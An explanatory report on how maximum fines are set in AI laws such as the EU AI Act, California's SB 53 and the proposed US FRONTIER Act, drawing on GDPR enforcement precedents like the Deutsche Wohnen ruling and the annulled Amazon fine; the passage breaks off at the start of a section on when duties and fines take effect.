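# Fines in proposed AI laws: how maximums are set, which safety duties they back, and what decides whether they are enforced

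## What a penalty clause in an AI law contains

A penalty clause is the part of a law that sets the consequence of breaking it. In laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the usual consequence is a fine, which a company pays to the state. A fine differs from damages, which compensate someone who was harmed, and from an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. The figure in headlines is nearly always the maximum fine, the most the law allows for a breach. The fine a company actually pays may be far lower, and companies cannot yet be fined for breaching some duties in these laws because those duties have not taken effect.

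The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its *Chapter XII* sets the fines, and legislators amended that chapter in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, *SB 1047*. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill was referred to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and is not law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, has a revised version, but the July text is a good example because its penalty clause is unusually complete.

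### The parts, in order

A penalty clause identifies the duties it enforces. In the July FRONTIER Act, the fine applies to a developer that "violates this section", so it backs every obligation in that section. California's SB 53 instead lists the breaches that carry a fine: failing to publish or send in a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own safety framework (the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models). Such lists can leave gaps. SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller developer that did not report an incident would break the law but owe no fine under that clause.

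A clause can also make a fine depend on harm as well as a breach. Under *SB 1047*, the main fine on developers would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a required test without causing such harm or creating such a threat could have faced an injunction, but not that fine.

The maximum fine also depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose the maximum is $1 million per violation and a developer publishes its safety framework 100 days late. The developer could be fined up to $1 million if the whole delay is one violation, or up to $100 million if each day is a new one. The FRONTIER Act explicitly counts each day as a new violation. SB 53 uses the words "per violation" without defining them, so the state's Attorney General could argue for counting by day, by document or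 by model, and a judge would decide.

An AI law can make a developer's state of mind relevant to whether it committed a violation, how much it is fined, or whether the violation is a crime. This choice affects how hard a case is to prove. For most duties in these texts, state of mind does not matter to the breach itself, so a developer that files a report late is in breach even if it only forgot. The rules for false statements are different. The FRONTIER Act prohibits a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement in its report on a new model, so the government would have to prove what the company knew. SB 53 omits "knowingly" but excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Under the EU AI Act, intent and negligence affect the size of the fine. Intent can also turn a civil matter into a crime. The Office of Rep. Lori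 Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes wilful defiance of an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act as a criminal offence, with a higher daily fine for any violation of such an order.

After the maximum, a penalty clause usually lists the factors that determine the actual fine. The European list includes the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the company's size and market share, the money it gained or saved, fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, and whether the company reported itself and cooperated. SB 53 names only one factor, the severity of the violation. A few clauses leave no discretion. The FRONTIER Act, for example, sets a fixed daily fine for operating a frontier model without a current registration.

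Who may bring the case matters as much as the size of the fine. In California only the Attorney General can sue, so if that office chooses not to, no fine is collected. The FRONTIER Act would also let the attorneys general of states that opt in to receive incident reports sue, though a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. Under either law, officials must persuade a judge before a fine is imposed. In Europe, an authority often sets the fine and the company then appeals, although some member states leave the decision to their courts. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, can directly fine companies within its remit, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase those fines. These arrangements affect the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that it will be imposed and upheld.

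Finally, some laws give the offender a period to correct the breach, which in the strict sense means that a company that corrects it in time pays no fine. Neither SB 53 nor the main penalty clause of the FRONTIER Act has such a period. Trahan's office mentions an opportunity to cure only before a provisional emergency order, and only if the danger leaves time for it. The European Union's amending regulation also allows time for correction, but this does not rule out a fine. The AI Office first sends the company its preliminary findings, and may accept binding promises from it and close the case. If the Office instead finds non-compliance, it can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and fine it for the past breach in the same decision.

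### Four ways to set the maximum

The developer in this example and the rates below are invented. The developer has a worldwide turnover (yearly revenue) of €10 billion, spent €200 million on the computing power for its latest model, and has been in breach of one duty for 90 days.

| Way of setting the maximum | Rule | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover-based fine | 2% of worldwide yearly turnover | €200 million |
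| Fixed fine | €2 million per violation | €2 million |
| Daily fine | €100,000 for each day of breach | €9 million |
| Share of training cost | 10% of the model's computing cost | €20 million |

A turnover-based fine grows with the company. In EU law, the turnover is that of the "undertaking", the whole economic unit, which is often a corporate group and not just the subsidiary that built the model. A fixed fine stays at the amount legislators set, even as companies grow. A daily fine increases the longer a company delays, so it suits breaches the company can correct at any time, such as failing to publish a document, better than it suits a single false statement.

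A fine based on training cost depends on the model and not on the rest of the developer's business. *SB 1047* measured that cost by the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training, so a developer with its own cheap data centre would not have faced a lower maximum. Salaries, data and failed experiments counted only if they were part of the computing power used for training. When computing gets cheaper, the maximum fine for a model of a given size falls, however dangerous the model is.

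Legislators also combine the methods. The FRONTIER Act's main penalty is a fixed fine that repeats daily. The AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments, a daily charge set as a percentage of a company's income, to force the company to obey an order. SB 1047 had a higher percentage for a second violation than for a first.

Turnover-based fines usually come paired with a fixed sum, and the maximum depends heavily on whether the law applies the higher or the lower of the two. If the pair is €10 million and 2% of turnover, the two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Under "whichever is higher", a company with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum of €10 million, a fifth of its yearly revenue, and one with a turnover of €10 billion faces €200 million. Under "whichever is lower", the small company's maximum drops to €1 million and the large company's to €10 million.

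A "whichever is higher" rule keeps the maximum fine from falling below a set level, while "whichever is lower" protects small companies but would unduly benefit large ones. The EU AI Act therefore applies "higher" as the general rule and "lower" to small and medium-sized enterprises. The 2026 amendment extended "lower" to small mid-cap enterprises, the next size class up, except where they engage in a practice the Act prohibits outright.

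### Revenue as the base of the fine, and revenue as the test of who is bound

These laws use revenue in two ways that are often confused. The EU AI Act sets the maximum fine as a percentage of revenue. SB 53 uses revenue as part of its coverage threshold, the amount of computing power, revenue or spending above which a law applies to a developer. A developer of frontier models counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue above that amount doesn't change the maximum fine, so a company with $600 million in revenue faces the same maximum per violation as one with $60 billion.

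A revenue test can miss a developer that spends billions on training before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act therefore counts a developer as large if it passes both a low threshold for revenue and a high threshold for spending on AI development, each measured over three years. A second, higher pair of thresholds defines a class of very large developers with extra duties, but neither pair is used to calculate the fine.

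Thresholds based on computing power can miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous. The EU AI Act lets the AI Office designate such a model individually, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out. California's legislators considered a slower version of that power for SB 53 but dropped it.

### The duties behind the fines

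CSIS compared nine texts as of June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. All nine included four safety duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. Most also included incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Outside audits were the most contested duty, and legislators in California and New York each put them into a bill and later removed them.

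| Safety duty | What the developer must do | What an enforcer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write a plan for severe risks and follow it | A missing plan or topic; conduct that departs from the plan |
| Publication | Put the plan and reports on new models online | A missing or incomplete document |
| Incident reports | Tell an authority within a set time | That an incident happened, and when the developer learned of it |
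| Audits | Hire an independent outside auditor | No auditor, no report, or a financial tie between the two |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Inform staff of their rights and not retaliate | A missing notice, a gagging contract, or retaliation |
| Risk assessment | Test whether a model could cause severe harm | No assessment, or an inadequate one |
| Mitigation | Reduce the risks found | That the remaining risk was too high |

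An official can check compliance with the publication duty from a desk, along with much of the framework, audit and whistleblower duties. Incident reporting is nearly as easy to check if the authority knows an incident happened, but it may not know. Records can show that a risk assessment was done, but not whether it was done well. Checking mitigation is almost entirely a matter of judging risk, and the evidence would come from experts on opposing sides.

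*SB 1047* would have left that judgement to a court. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of it. In judging reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these factors relevant but not conclusive.

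SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, the Attorney General can compare the company's conduct with what it wrote. But a vague framework is easier to obey than an exacting one. The FRONTIER Act keeps an annual audit of whether large developers follow their frameworks, and for the very large ones it adds a continuing assessment, by a licensed outside body, of whether the framework is good enough. That assessment depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to determine than whether a developer followed its framework.

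CSIS observes that the stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that stayed close to what companies already did became law. As a result, the American duties that fines now back tend to be ones an official can check from documents.

### Duties that someone has yet to write

Many AI laws leave part of a duty to deferred regulation, meaning rules that a government or agency writes after the law has passed. This makes sense because technical tests go out of date faster than parliaments can amend statutes, and an agency can hire people who understand the tests. European legislators wrote the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms because the technology was so new, and left the detail to a voluntary code of practice. *SB 1047* left it to a state agency to write the rules for auditors and update the bill's computing thresholds. The FRONTIER Act gives a new official in the Commerce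 Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and lets that official raise the coverage thresholds later, but not lower them.

Nobody can be fined for breaching a duty that has no content yet, so a maximum fine has no effect if the rule defining the duty is never written. Courts in Europe and the United States also expect a law to give fair warning of what it forbids before the state punishes anyone under it.

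How much this matters depends on the drafting. Under the July FRONTIER Act, large developers would need a published safety framework one year after enactment. The bill itself lists what the framework must cover, so officials could enforce that much even if the regulations were late. The duty of very large developers to hire an outside assessor depends more on the Commerce Department. It would begin up to a year after the Department licenses the first assessor with room for a client, and the Department needs licensing rules before it can license anyone. Without a licensed assessor, the duty would not begin and no developer could be fined for breaching it. If the Department took its full 180 days to write the rules and issued a licence the next day, the deadline for hiring an assessor would still fall about eighteen months after enactment.

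A law can also set out a duty in full but delay when it takes effect. The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems were due to apply in August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, such as biometrics, and in August 2027 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028, because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. American states have set delayed starting dates from the outset. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives January 2027 for New York's law on frontier models and 2028 for the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

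## The European data protection fines that AI laws copied

Long before AI laws, European legislators set maximum fines as a percentage of worldwide turnover, first for cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or share out markets, and later for the misuse of personal data. The data protection version, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, which is long enough to show how large the fines are in practice and whether courts uphold them.

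### From cartels to personal data

EU competition law caps a fine at 10% of turnover, a limit that already appeared in Regulation No 17 of 1962. In a judgment reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, EU judges called the cap reasonable, given the interests at stake in infringements such as cartels. They also saw it as a limit on the European Commission, whose power to set the amount of a fine might otherwise be excessive.

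The current rule is in Article 23(2) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2009), adopted in 2002 and consolidated in 2009. The European Commission explains that the 10% limit applies to the undertaking's total turnover in the business year before the decision. Below that limit, the amount depends on the gravity and duration of the infringement. The fine is meant to deter other companies as well as the offender.

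Before the GDPR, the maximum fine for a data protection infringement in Europe was generally below €1 million, and average fines were in the low tens of thousands, according to the law firm White & Case. Article 83 of the GDPR introduced two tiers of much higher maximums. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year for breaches of duties such as keeping data secure, and €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, of people's rights over their data or of an authority's order. For companies, the higher figure in each tier applies, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million.

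The competition cap is a single percentage of turnover. The GDPR added fixed sums and split the maximum into two tiers. The EU AI Act kept the fixed sums but has three tiers, with a top rate of 7%. It also repeats the GDPR's requirement that fines be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and much of the GDPR's list of factors for setting the amount. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not base their fines on turnover.

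### How an authority works out the amount

Article 83 sets maximum fines but no minimums or fixed amounts for particular infringements. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, therefore published a common method in its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023).

An authority first decides how many punishable acts the case involves. If a company breaks several provisions through the same or linked uses of data, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious violation. The authority therefore cannot multiply the maximum by the number of provisions broken. SB 53 leaves open whether its maximum can be multiplied this way, because it does not define "per violation".

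The authority then rates the seriousness of the infringement as low, medium or high. It considers how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected, how much damage they suffered, how sensitive the data was, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. Each rating has a range of starting amounts, set as a share of the legal maximum. For companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, the authority may then reduce the starting amount, with larger reductions for smaller companies.

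The table applies these ranges to two companies that have breached an upper-tier duty. One has a turnover of €3 billion, so its maximum fine is €120 million. The other has a turnover of €45 million and a maximum fine of €20 million, and its starting amount falls to between 1.5% and 10% of the unadjusted figure.

| Seriousness | Share of the maximum | Starting amount, turnover €3 billion | Starting amount, turnover €45 million |
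|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | up to €12 million | up to €200,000 |
| Medium | 10–20% | €12–24 million | €30,000–400,000 |
| High | 20–100% | €24–120 million | €60,000–2 million |

For very small companies, the legal maximum is almost useless for predicting the fine. One of the EDPB's hypothetical examples is a dating app with an annual turnover of €500,000 that sold sensitive data about its users. The legal maximum is €20 million, forty times its turnover. The authority in the example classes the breach as highly serious but cuts the starting amount to 0.25% of what it would otherwise be, which leaves between €10,000 and €50,000.

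The authority then adjusts the fine for aggravating and mitigating factors. Earlier infringements can raise it, but a clean record doesn't lower it, because the EDPB regards compliance as the norm. Ordinary cooperation is also neutral, as is reporting a breach that the law required the company to report. A company is treated more leniently if it limits the damage before it learns of an investigation. Profit from the infringement counts against it. In another example, a company with a turnover of €45 million sold a marketing database without people's consent, and the authority raised the fine from a starting amount of €150,000 to €200,000 because the company had gained from the sale.

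Finally, the authority checks that the fine does not exceed the legal maximum and considers whether it is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. It can still raise or lower the fine. The guidelines do not require it to publish the exact starting amount or the weight it gave each factor, so outsiders often cannot reconstruct the calculation. They can work out a large company's maximum fine from its accounts, but for a highly serious breach, even the starting amount could be anywhere from a fifth of that maximum to all of it.

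### Whose turnover counts

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained in *Case C-807/21* (2023), known as Deutsche Wohnen, why the turnover of the whole undertaking counts. The GDPR borrows the term "undertaking" from competition law, and the judges reasoned that a fine can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive only if it reflects the real economic capacity of the company fined. For a subsidiary with a turnover of €100 million in a group with €10 billion, the upper-tier maximum is €400 million, compared with €20 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counted.

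Danish prosecutors accused ILVA, a furniture retailer in the Lars Larsen Group, of mishandling the data of 350,000 customers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they asked for a fine of 1.5 million Danish kroner based on the group's turnover, but the lower court imposed 100,000 kroner based on ILVA's turnover alone. On appeal, the High Court of Western Denmark asked the CJEU whose turnover should count. As Pingen reported in *ECJ* (2025), the CJEU ruled that group turnover determines the maximum fine, but that the actual fine must still be proportionate to the infringement. Pingen adds that the ruling could become a precedent for the EU AI Act.

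Under the case law that the EDPB summarises, an authority may presume that a parent controls a subsidiary if it owns all or nearly all of the shares, and the companies must prove otherwise. If the parent owns less, the authority must show that the parent actually exercised decisive influence. Some large technology companies hold minority stakes in AI developers, and an enforcer that followed this case law would have to prove such influence before adding the investor's turnover to the developer's.

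### What authorities have imposed

European authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). The most recent year accounted for about €1.2 billion, roughly the same as the year before. The law firm counted only public fines, and its French figure may include fines imposed under other privacy laws.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €4.04 billion of the total, or 57%, and eight of the ten largest fines. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator is the main one responsible for them. France followed with €1.1 billion and Luxembourg with €746.6 million, nearly all of it from one fine on Amazon.

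The largest fine is the €1.2 billion that the Irish authority imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. It was slightly more than 1% of Meta's 2022 revenue of about $117 billion, or over a quarter of the 4% maximum. The second largest, Amazon's €746 million fine in 2021, was about 0.2% of the company's 2020 revenue of $386 billion, or roughly 6% of the maximum. The third largest is the €530 million that the Irish authority imposed on TikTok in April 2025 over transfers of data to China.

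These figures count fines imposed, and the amount collected is lower. Companies can appeal, which may suspend payment for years. DLA Piper warns that successful appeals may affect its totals. Its survey still included the Amazon fine, which was overturned two months later. Without that fine, the European total drops to about €6.4 billion, Ireland's share rises to 64%, and Luxembourg's total since 2018 falls to less than €1 million. Luxembourg's authority imposed six fines in 2025, ranging from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026).

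### Deutsche Wohnen and the need for fault

The Amazon fine was overturned because of the other half of the Deutsche Wohnen ruling, on fault. Deutsche Wohnen is a German property company whose group held about 163,000 homes. In 2017 Berlin's data protection authority found that the group was keeping tenants' data, such as proof of identity and financial records, in a system that gave no way to check whether the storage was necessary. The authority asked the company to erase the files by the end of the year, and the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million for an intentional infringement.

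A Berlin court closed the case because it read German law as allowing an authority to fine a company only after attributing the offence to an identified person, such as a director. The appeal court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR allows such a condition, and whether a company can be fined for a breach that was nobody's fault.

The company lost on the first question. A company is responsible for infringements by anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business, and the authority does not have to name that person or show that management knew. National law cannot add a condition that the GDPR does not contain.

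The judges ruled in companies' favour on fault, holding that an authority must establish intent or negligence before it can impose any fine. The German, Estonian and Norwegian governments and the Council of the EU had inferred that member states could allow fines without fault. The judges disagreed because Article 83 lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors an authority must consider, and none of its factors suggests that a company can be liable without wrongdoing. Letting each state decide would also make data protection and the conditions of competition vary across the EU.

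The standard is fairly easy to meet, because a company is at fault if it "could not be unaware" that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it actually knew. But the authority has to assess whether the company was at fault, and Luxembourg's authority had not done so.

### The €746 million fine on Amazon

In July 2021 Luxembourg's National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) fined Amazon €746 million over its use of personal data for targeted advertising. It also ordered the company to change its practices or pay a penalty of €746,000 a day. Amazon appealed, and the Administrative Tribunal upheld the decision on 18 March 2025. CNPD (2025) noted at the time that the decision's effects remained suspended while a further appeal was possible or under way.

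On 12 March 2026 the higher Administrative Court annulled the fine, though it agreed that Amazon had broken the law. The judges confirmed that Amazon was not justified in relying on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for the advertising, and that it had given people too little information. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) also reports breaches of people's rights to see, correct and erase their data.

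The CNPD's error was that it never asked whether Amazon had been negligent. It accepted that the violations were unintentional, and counted this in Amazon's favour when it set the amount. But under Deutsche Wohnen, it could fine Amazon for unintentional violations only if the company had been negligent. The CJEU gave that ruling more than two years after the CNPD's decision, but it still applied, because a CJEU interpretation states what the law has meant since it took effect. The judges in Luxembourg could not assess negligence themselves, because Amazon would then have lost the chance to challenge a first decision on the point.

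In its statement on the ruling, the CNPD (2026) says that the court endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety" and annulled the fine because of later case law. PPC Land, however, reports another defect that would have been enough to annul the fine even if the CNPD had proved negligence. The CNPD had treated a fine as the normal consequence of a violation and had not considered whether a reprimand or an order would suffice. The court also set aside a finding on the right to object to the use of one's data, because Amazon had no chance to answer that charge during the investigation.

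The case is now back with the CNPD, which can still impose a new fine. It must first decide whether Amazon was at least negligent in each confirmed violation, judged by the law and practice of the time, and then whether a fine is a proportionate response to conduct that has since stopped. The CNPD accepted in 2021 that Amazon had acted in good faith, but it could still find negligence, since a company can be negligent without knowing that it is breaking the law. An appeal can also reduce a fine without annulling it, as in December 2025, when France's highest administrative court cut a separate fine on an Amazon logistics company from €32 million to €15 million.

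The same argument could arise under the EU AI Act, which also lists intent and negligence among the factors for setting a fine. An authority that considered fault only when adjusting the amount would risk repeating the CNPD's mistake. Negligence may also be harder to prove where a duty is new and no regulator or court has yet explained what it requires.

### Slow cases and changes in behaviour

The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies that operate in several member states. The authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads the case, even if the complaint came from elsewhere. This spares companies parallel investigations, but privacy campaigners have long argued that it makes enforcement slow, because a few authorities, above all Ireland's, handle most of the cases against large technology companies. Other national authorities can object to the lead authority's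 draft decision, and the EDPB settles the dispute, as it did with Irish drafts on Twitter and on Meta's Facebook.

The authority's slowness caused less than half the delay in the Amazon case. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, complained to the French authority on 28 May 2018, three days after the GDPR began to apply. The case went to Luxembourg, where the CNPD opened its investigation in April 2019 and decided in July 2021, a little over three years after the complaint. The courts then took another four years and eight months to reach a judgment that left the fine undecided. The AI Office can fine companies directly, without a national lead authority, in the cases it handles, but companies can still challenge those fines in court.

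Amazon did change its conduct: by January 2026 it was asking users for consent to targeted advertising. The CNPD credits its own action with bringing the company into full compliance, but it is hard to tell which part of that action mattered, because a judge had suspended the order to change in December 2021 and Amazon never had to pay the fine. Amazon may have acted because it expected to lose on the legality of its advertising, as it eventually did, or because a tribunal had upheld the fine in 2025 and payment looked likely. Pressure on targeted advertising elsewhere in Europe may also have contributed. One company's case, with no comparison group, is not enough to separate these explanations, and the compliance order alone might have produced the same result.

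## The EU AI Act: fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover

The EU AI Act has separate penalty clauses for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished product, such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. A general-purpose model is the large model underneath, which companies can build into many products. Article 99 sets the maximum fines for systems, which reach 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities impose most of them. Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3%, and only the European Commission can impose them.

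### The three tiers of Article 99

The European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted Article 99 with three tiers, each pairing a fixed sum with a share of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

- €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

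The maximum is normally the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. As under the GDPR, turnover is measured across the whole undertaking. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above €500 million in the upper two tiers and €750 million in the lowest.

Prohibited practices include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. On 2 December 2026 a further ban took effect, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Even a developer who never intended such use breaches the ban by marketing a system for which this output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals of the amending law that introduced the ban, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*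 (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), list examples such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Authorities enforcing this ban, which carries the 7% maximum, must therefore judge how good a developer's safeguards are.

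The middle tier covers the companies that make, import, distribute or professionally use high-risk systems, and the bodies that certify them. It also covers transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. It does not cover the duty to support AI literacy among staff or the duty of some users to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the penalty for breaching those two duties depends on national law. But since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can fine a company within its remit under the 3% tier for breaching any applicable provision, whether or not Article 99 lists it.

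The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in every tier, and to small mid-caps (companies larger than SMEs but with fewer than 750 employees) in every tier except the top one. The table shows the maximum fines for three invented companies under these rules and under Article 101.

| Breach | SME, turnover €40 million | Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | Large company, turnover €10 billion |
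|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €2.8 million | €35 million | €700 million |
| Most other duties for systems | €1.2 million | €3 million | €300 million |
| Misleading information about a system | €400,000 | €1 million | €100 million |
| Breach by a model provider (Article 101) | €15 million | €15 million | €300 million |

The small mid-cap's maximum for a prohibited practice is 35% of its turnover, five times the share for either of the other companies. Article 101, which covers the last row, has no lower-figure rule for small companies. A start-up that provides a general-purpose model could therefore in principle owe more than a third of its yearly revenue, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

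Authorities weigh the same factors when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. These factors include the AI system's purpose and the company's size and market share, which are not on the GDPR's list. Public bodies may face small fines or none, because each member state decides to what extent authorities can fine its public sector. For the EU's own institutions, the maximum is €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and €750,000 for any other violation.

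### How the percentages moved

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had a lower top rate than the final law but higher rates in the lower tiers. The Council, which represents member states' governments, kept those rates in its negotiating position of December 2022 but halved the percentages for SMEs. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for a higher maximum for prohibited practices and lower ones for most other breaches.

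| Stage | Prohibited practices | Most other duties | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | €30 million or 6% | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | €40 million or 7% | €10 million or 2% | €5 million or 1% |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | €35 million or 7% | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1.5% |
| Final text, 2024 | €35 million or 7% | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |

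The 1.5% figure in some summaries of the Act probably comes from the December 2023 announcements. It never applied to model providers, and it is not in the final text.

Only the top rate rose between 2021 and 2024. The maximum changed most for breaches of the rules on the quality of data used to train high-risk systems. It fell from 6% to 3% because the Commission had put those rules in the top tier, alongside prohibited practices, and the final law puts them in the middle tier. Parliament had wanted a 4% maximum.

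The 2021 proposal had no fines for general-purpose models because it had no duties for them. Parliament's 2023 position introduced duties for what it called foundation models, with a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The final negotiations produced the separate clause that became Article 101.

### Article 101: fines on model providers

The Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, has the same figures, so the amending law did not change them. A provider risks a fine if it:

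- infringes the Act's rules for models
- withholds documents or information that the Commission has requested, or supplies misleading ones
- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model
- refuses the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine for misleading the Commission about a model is 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with 1% for misleading an authority about a system. The higher maximum makes sense because much of the evidence about a model's dangers comes from its developer's own tests.

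Article 101 also allows the Commission to fine a model provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 99 leaves the courts to decide whether a fine requires fault, the question on which Luxembourg's regulator lost its fine against Amazon.

A company that makes both a model and a product built on it can face both clauses. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It applies the tiers of Article 99 to all these systems. If the large company in the table built a chatbot on its own model, its maximum fine would be €300 million for breaching the model rules and €700 million for a prohibited practice involving the chatbot. The 7% maximum that some summaries give for model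 developers therefore applies to some of their products but not to the models themselves.

For systems in its remit, the AI Office can add periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day a company fails to comply. The more natural reading of this is 5% of an average day's turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for the large company. The wording could also be read literally as 5% of a year's turnover every day, which would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days. Where the AI Office finds non-compliance, it can also reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments for model providers in passing but sets no rate for them.

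### The safety duties behind Article 101

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, though the Act relaxes this for open-source models.

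The main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level at which US bills start to call a model a frontier model. Its provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
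- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A developer has limited room to avoid these duties by keeping a model in-house. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. This rule does not apply to models used only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, unless the model poses systemic risk.

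The Act requires evaluation and risk mitigation but does not define how much evaluation is enough or how much risk may remain after mitigation. This makes these duties harder to enforce than incident reporting. A code of practice fills in some of this detail.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, researchers and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework and to analyse four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for the first incident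 report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign, citing legal uncertainty. All of these companies, including Meta, have the same duties under the Act and face the same maximum fine.

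Signing the code mainly changes how a provider shows that it complies. A signatory can point to the code, which the Commission has judged adequate. A company that did not sign must persuade the Commission that its alternative means of showing compliance are adequate.

Signing a code can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account. The article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A provider that kept nearly all its commitments could reasonably ask for a lower fine, but a broken commitment might help the Commission prove negligence, because the provider had agreed to it in writing.

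A company that follows the code can still be fined. According to the recitals of the amending law, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. European technical standards do create that presumption once the Commission has published references to them, so an authority must assume that a company following a standard complies with the duties it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. In practice, though, the Commission would struggle to justify a large fine on a company that had followed a code the Commission had found adequate.

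The Commission also promised that, in the first year, if a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it comply. That period ended in August 2026, when the power to fine began.

### When the duties and the fines begin

The AI Act phases in its duties and its penalties separately, so some duties applied for months before anyone could be fined for breaching them.

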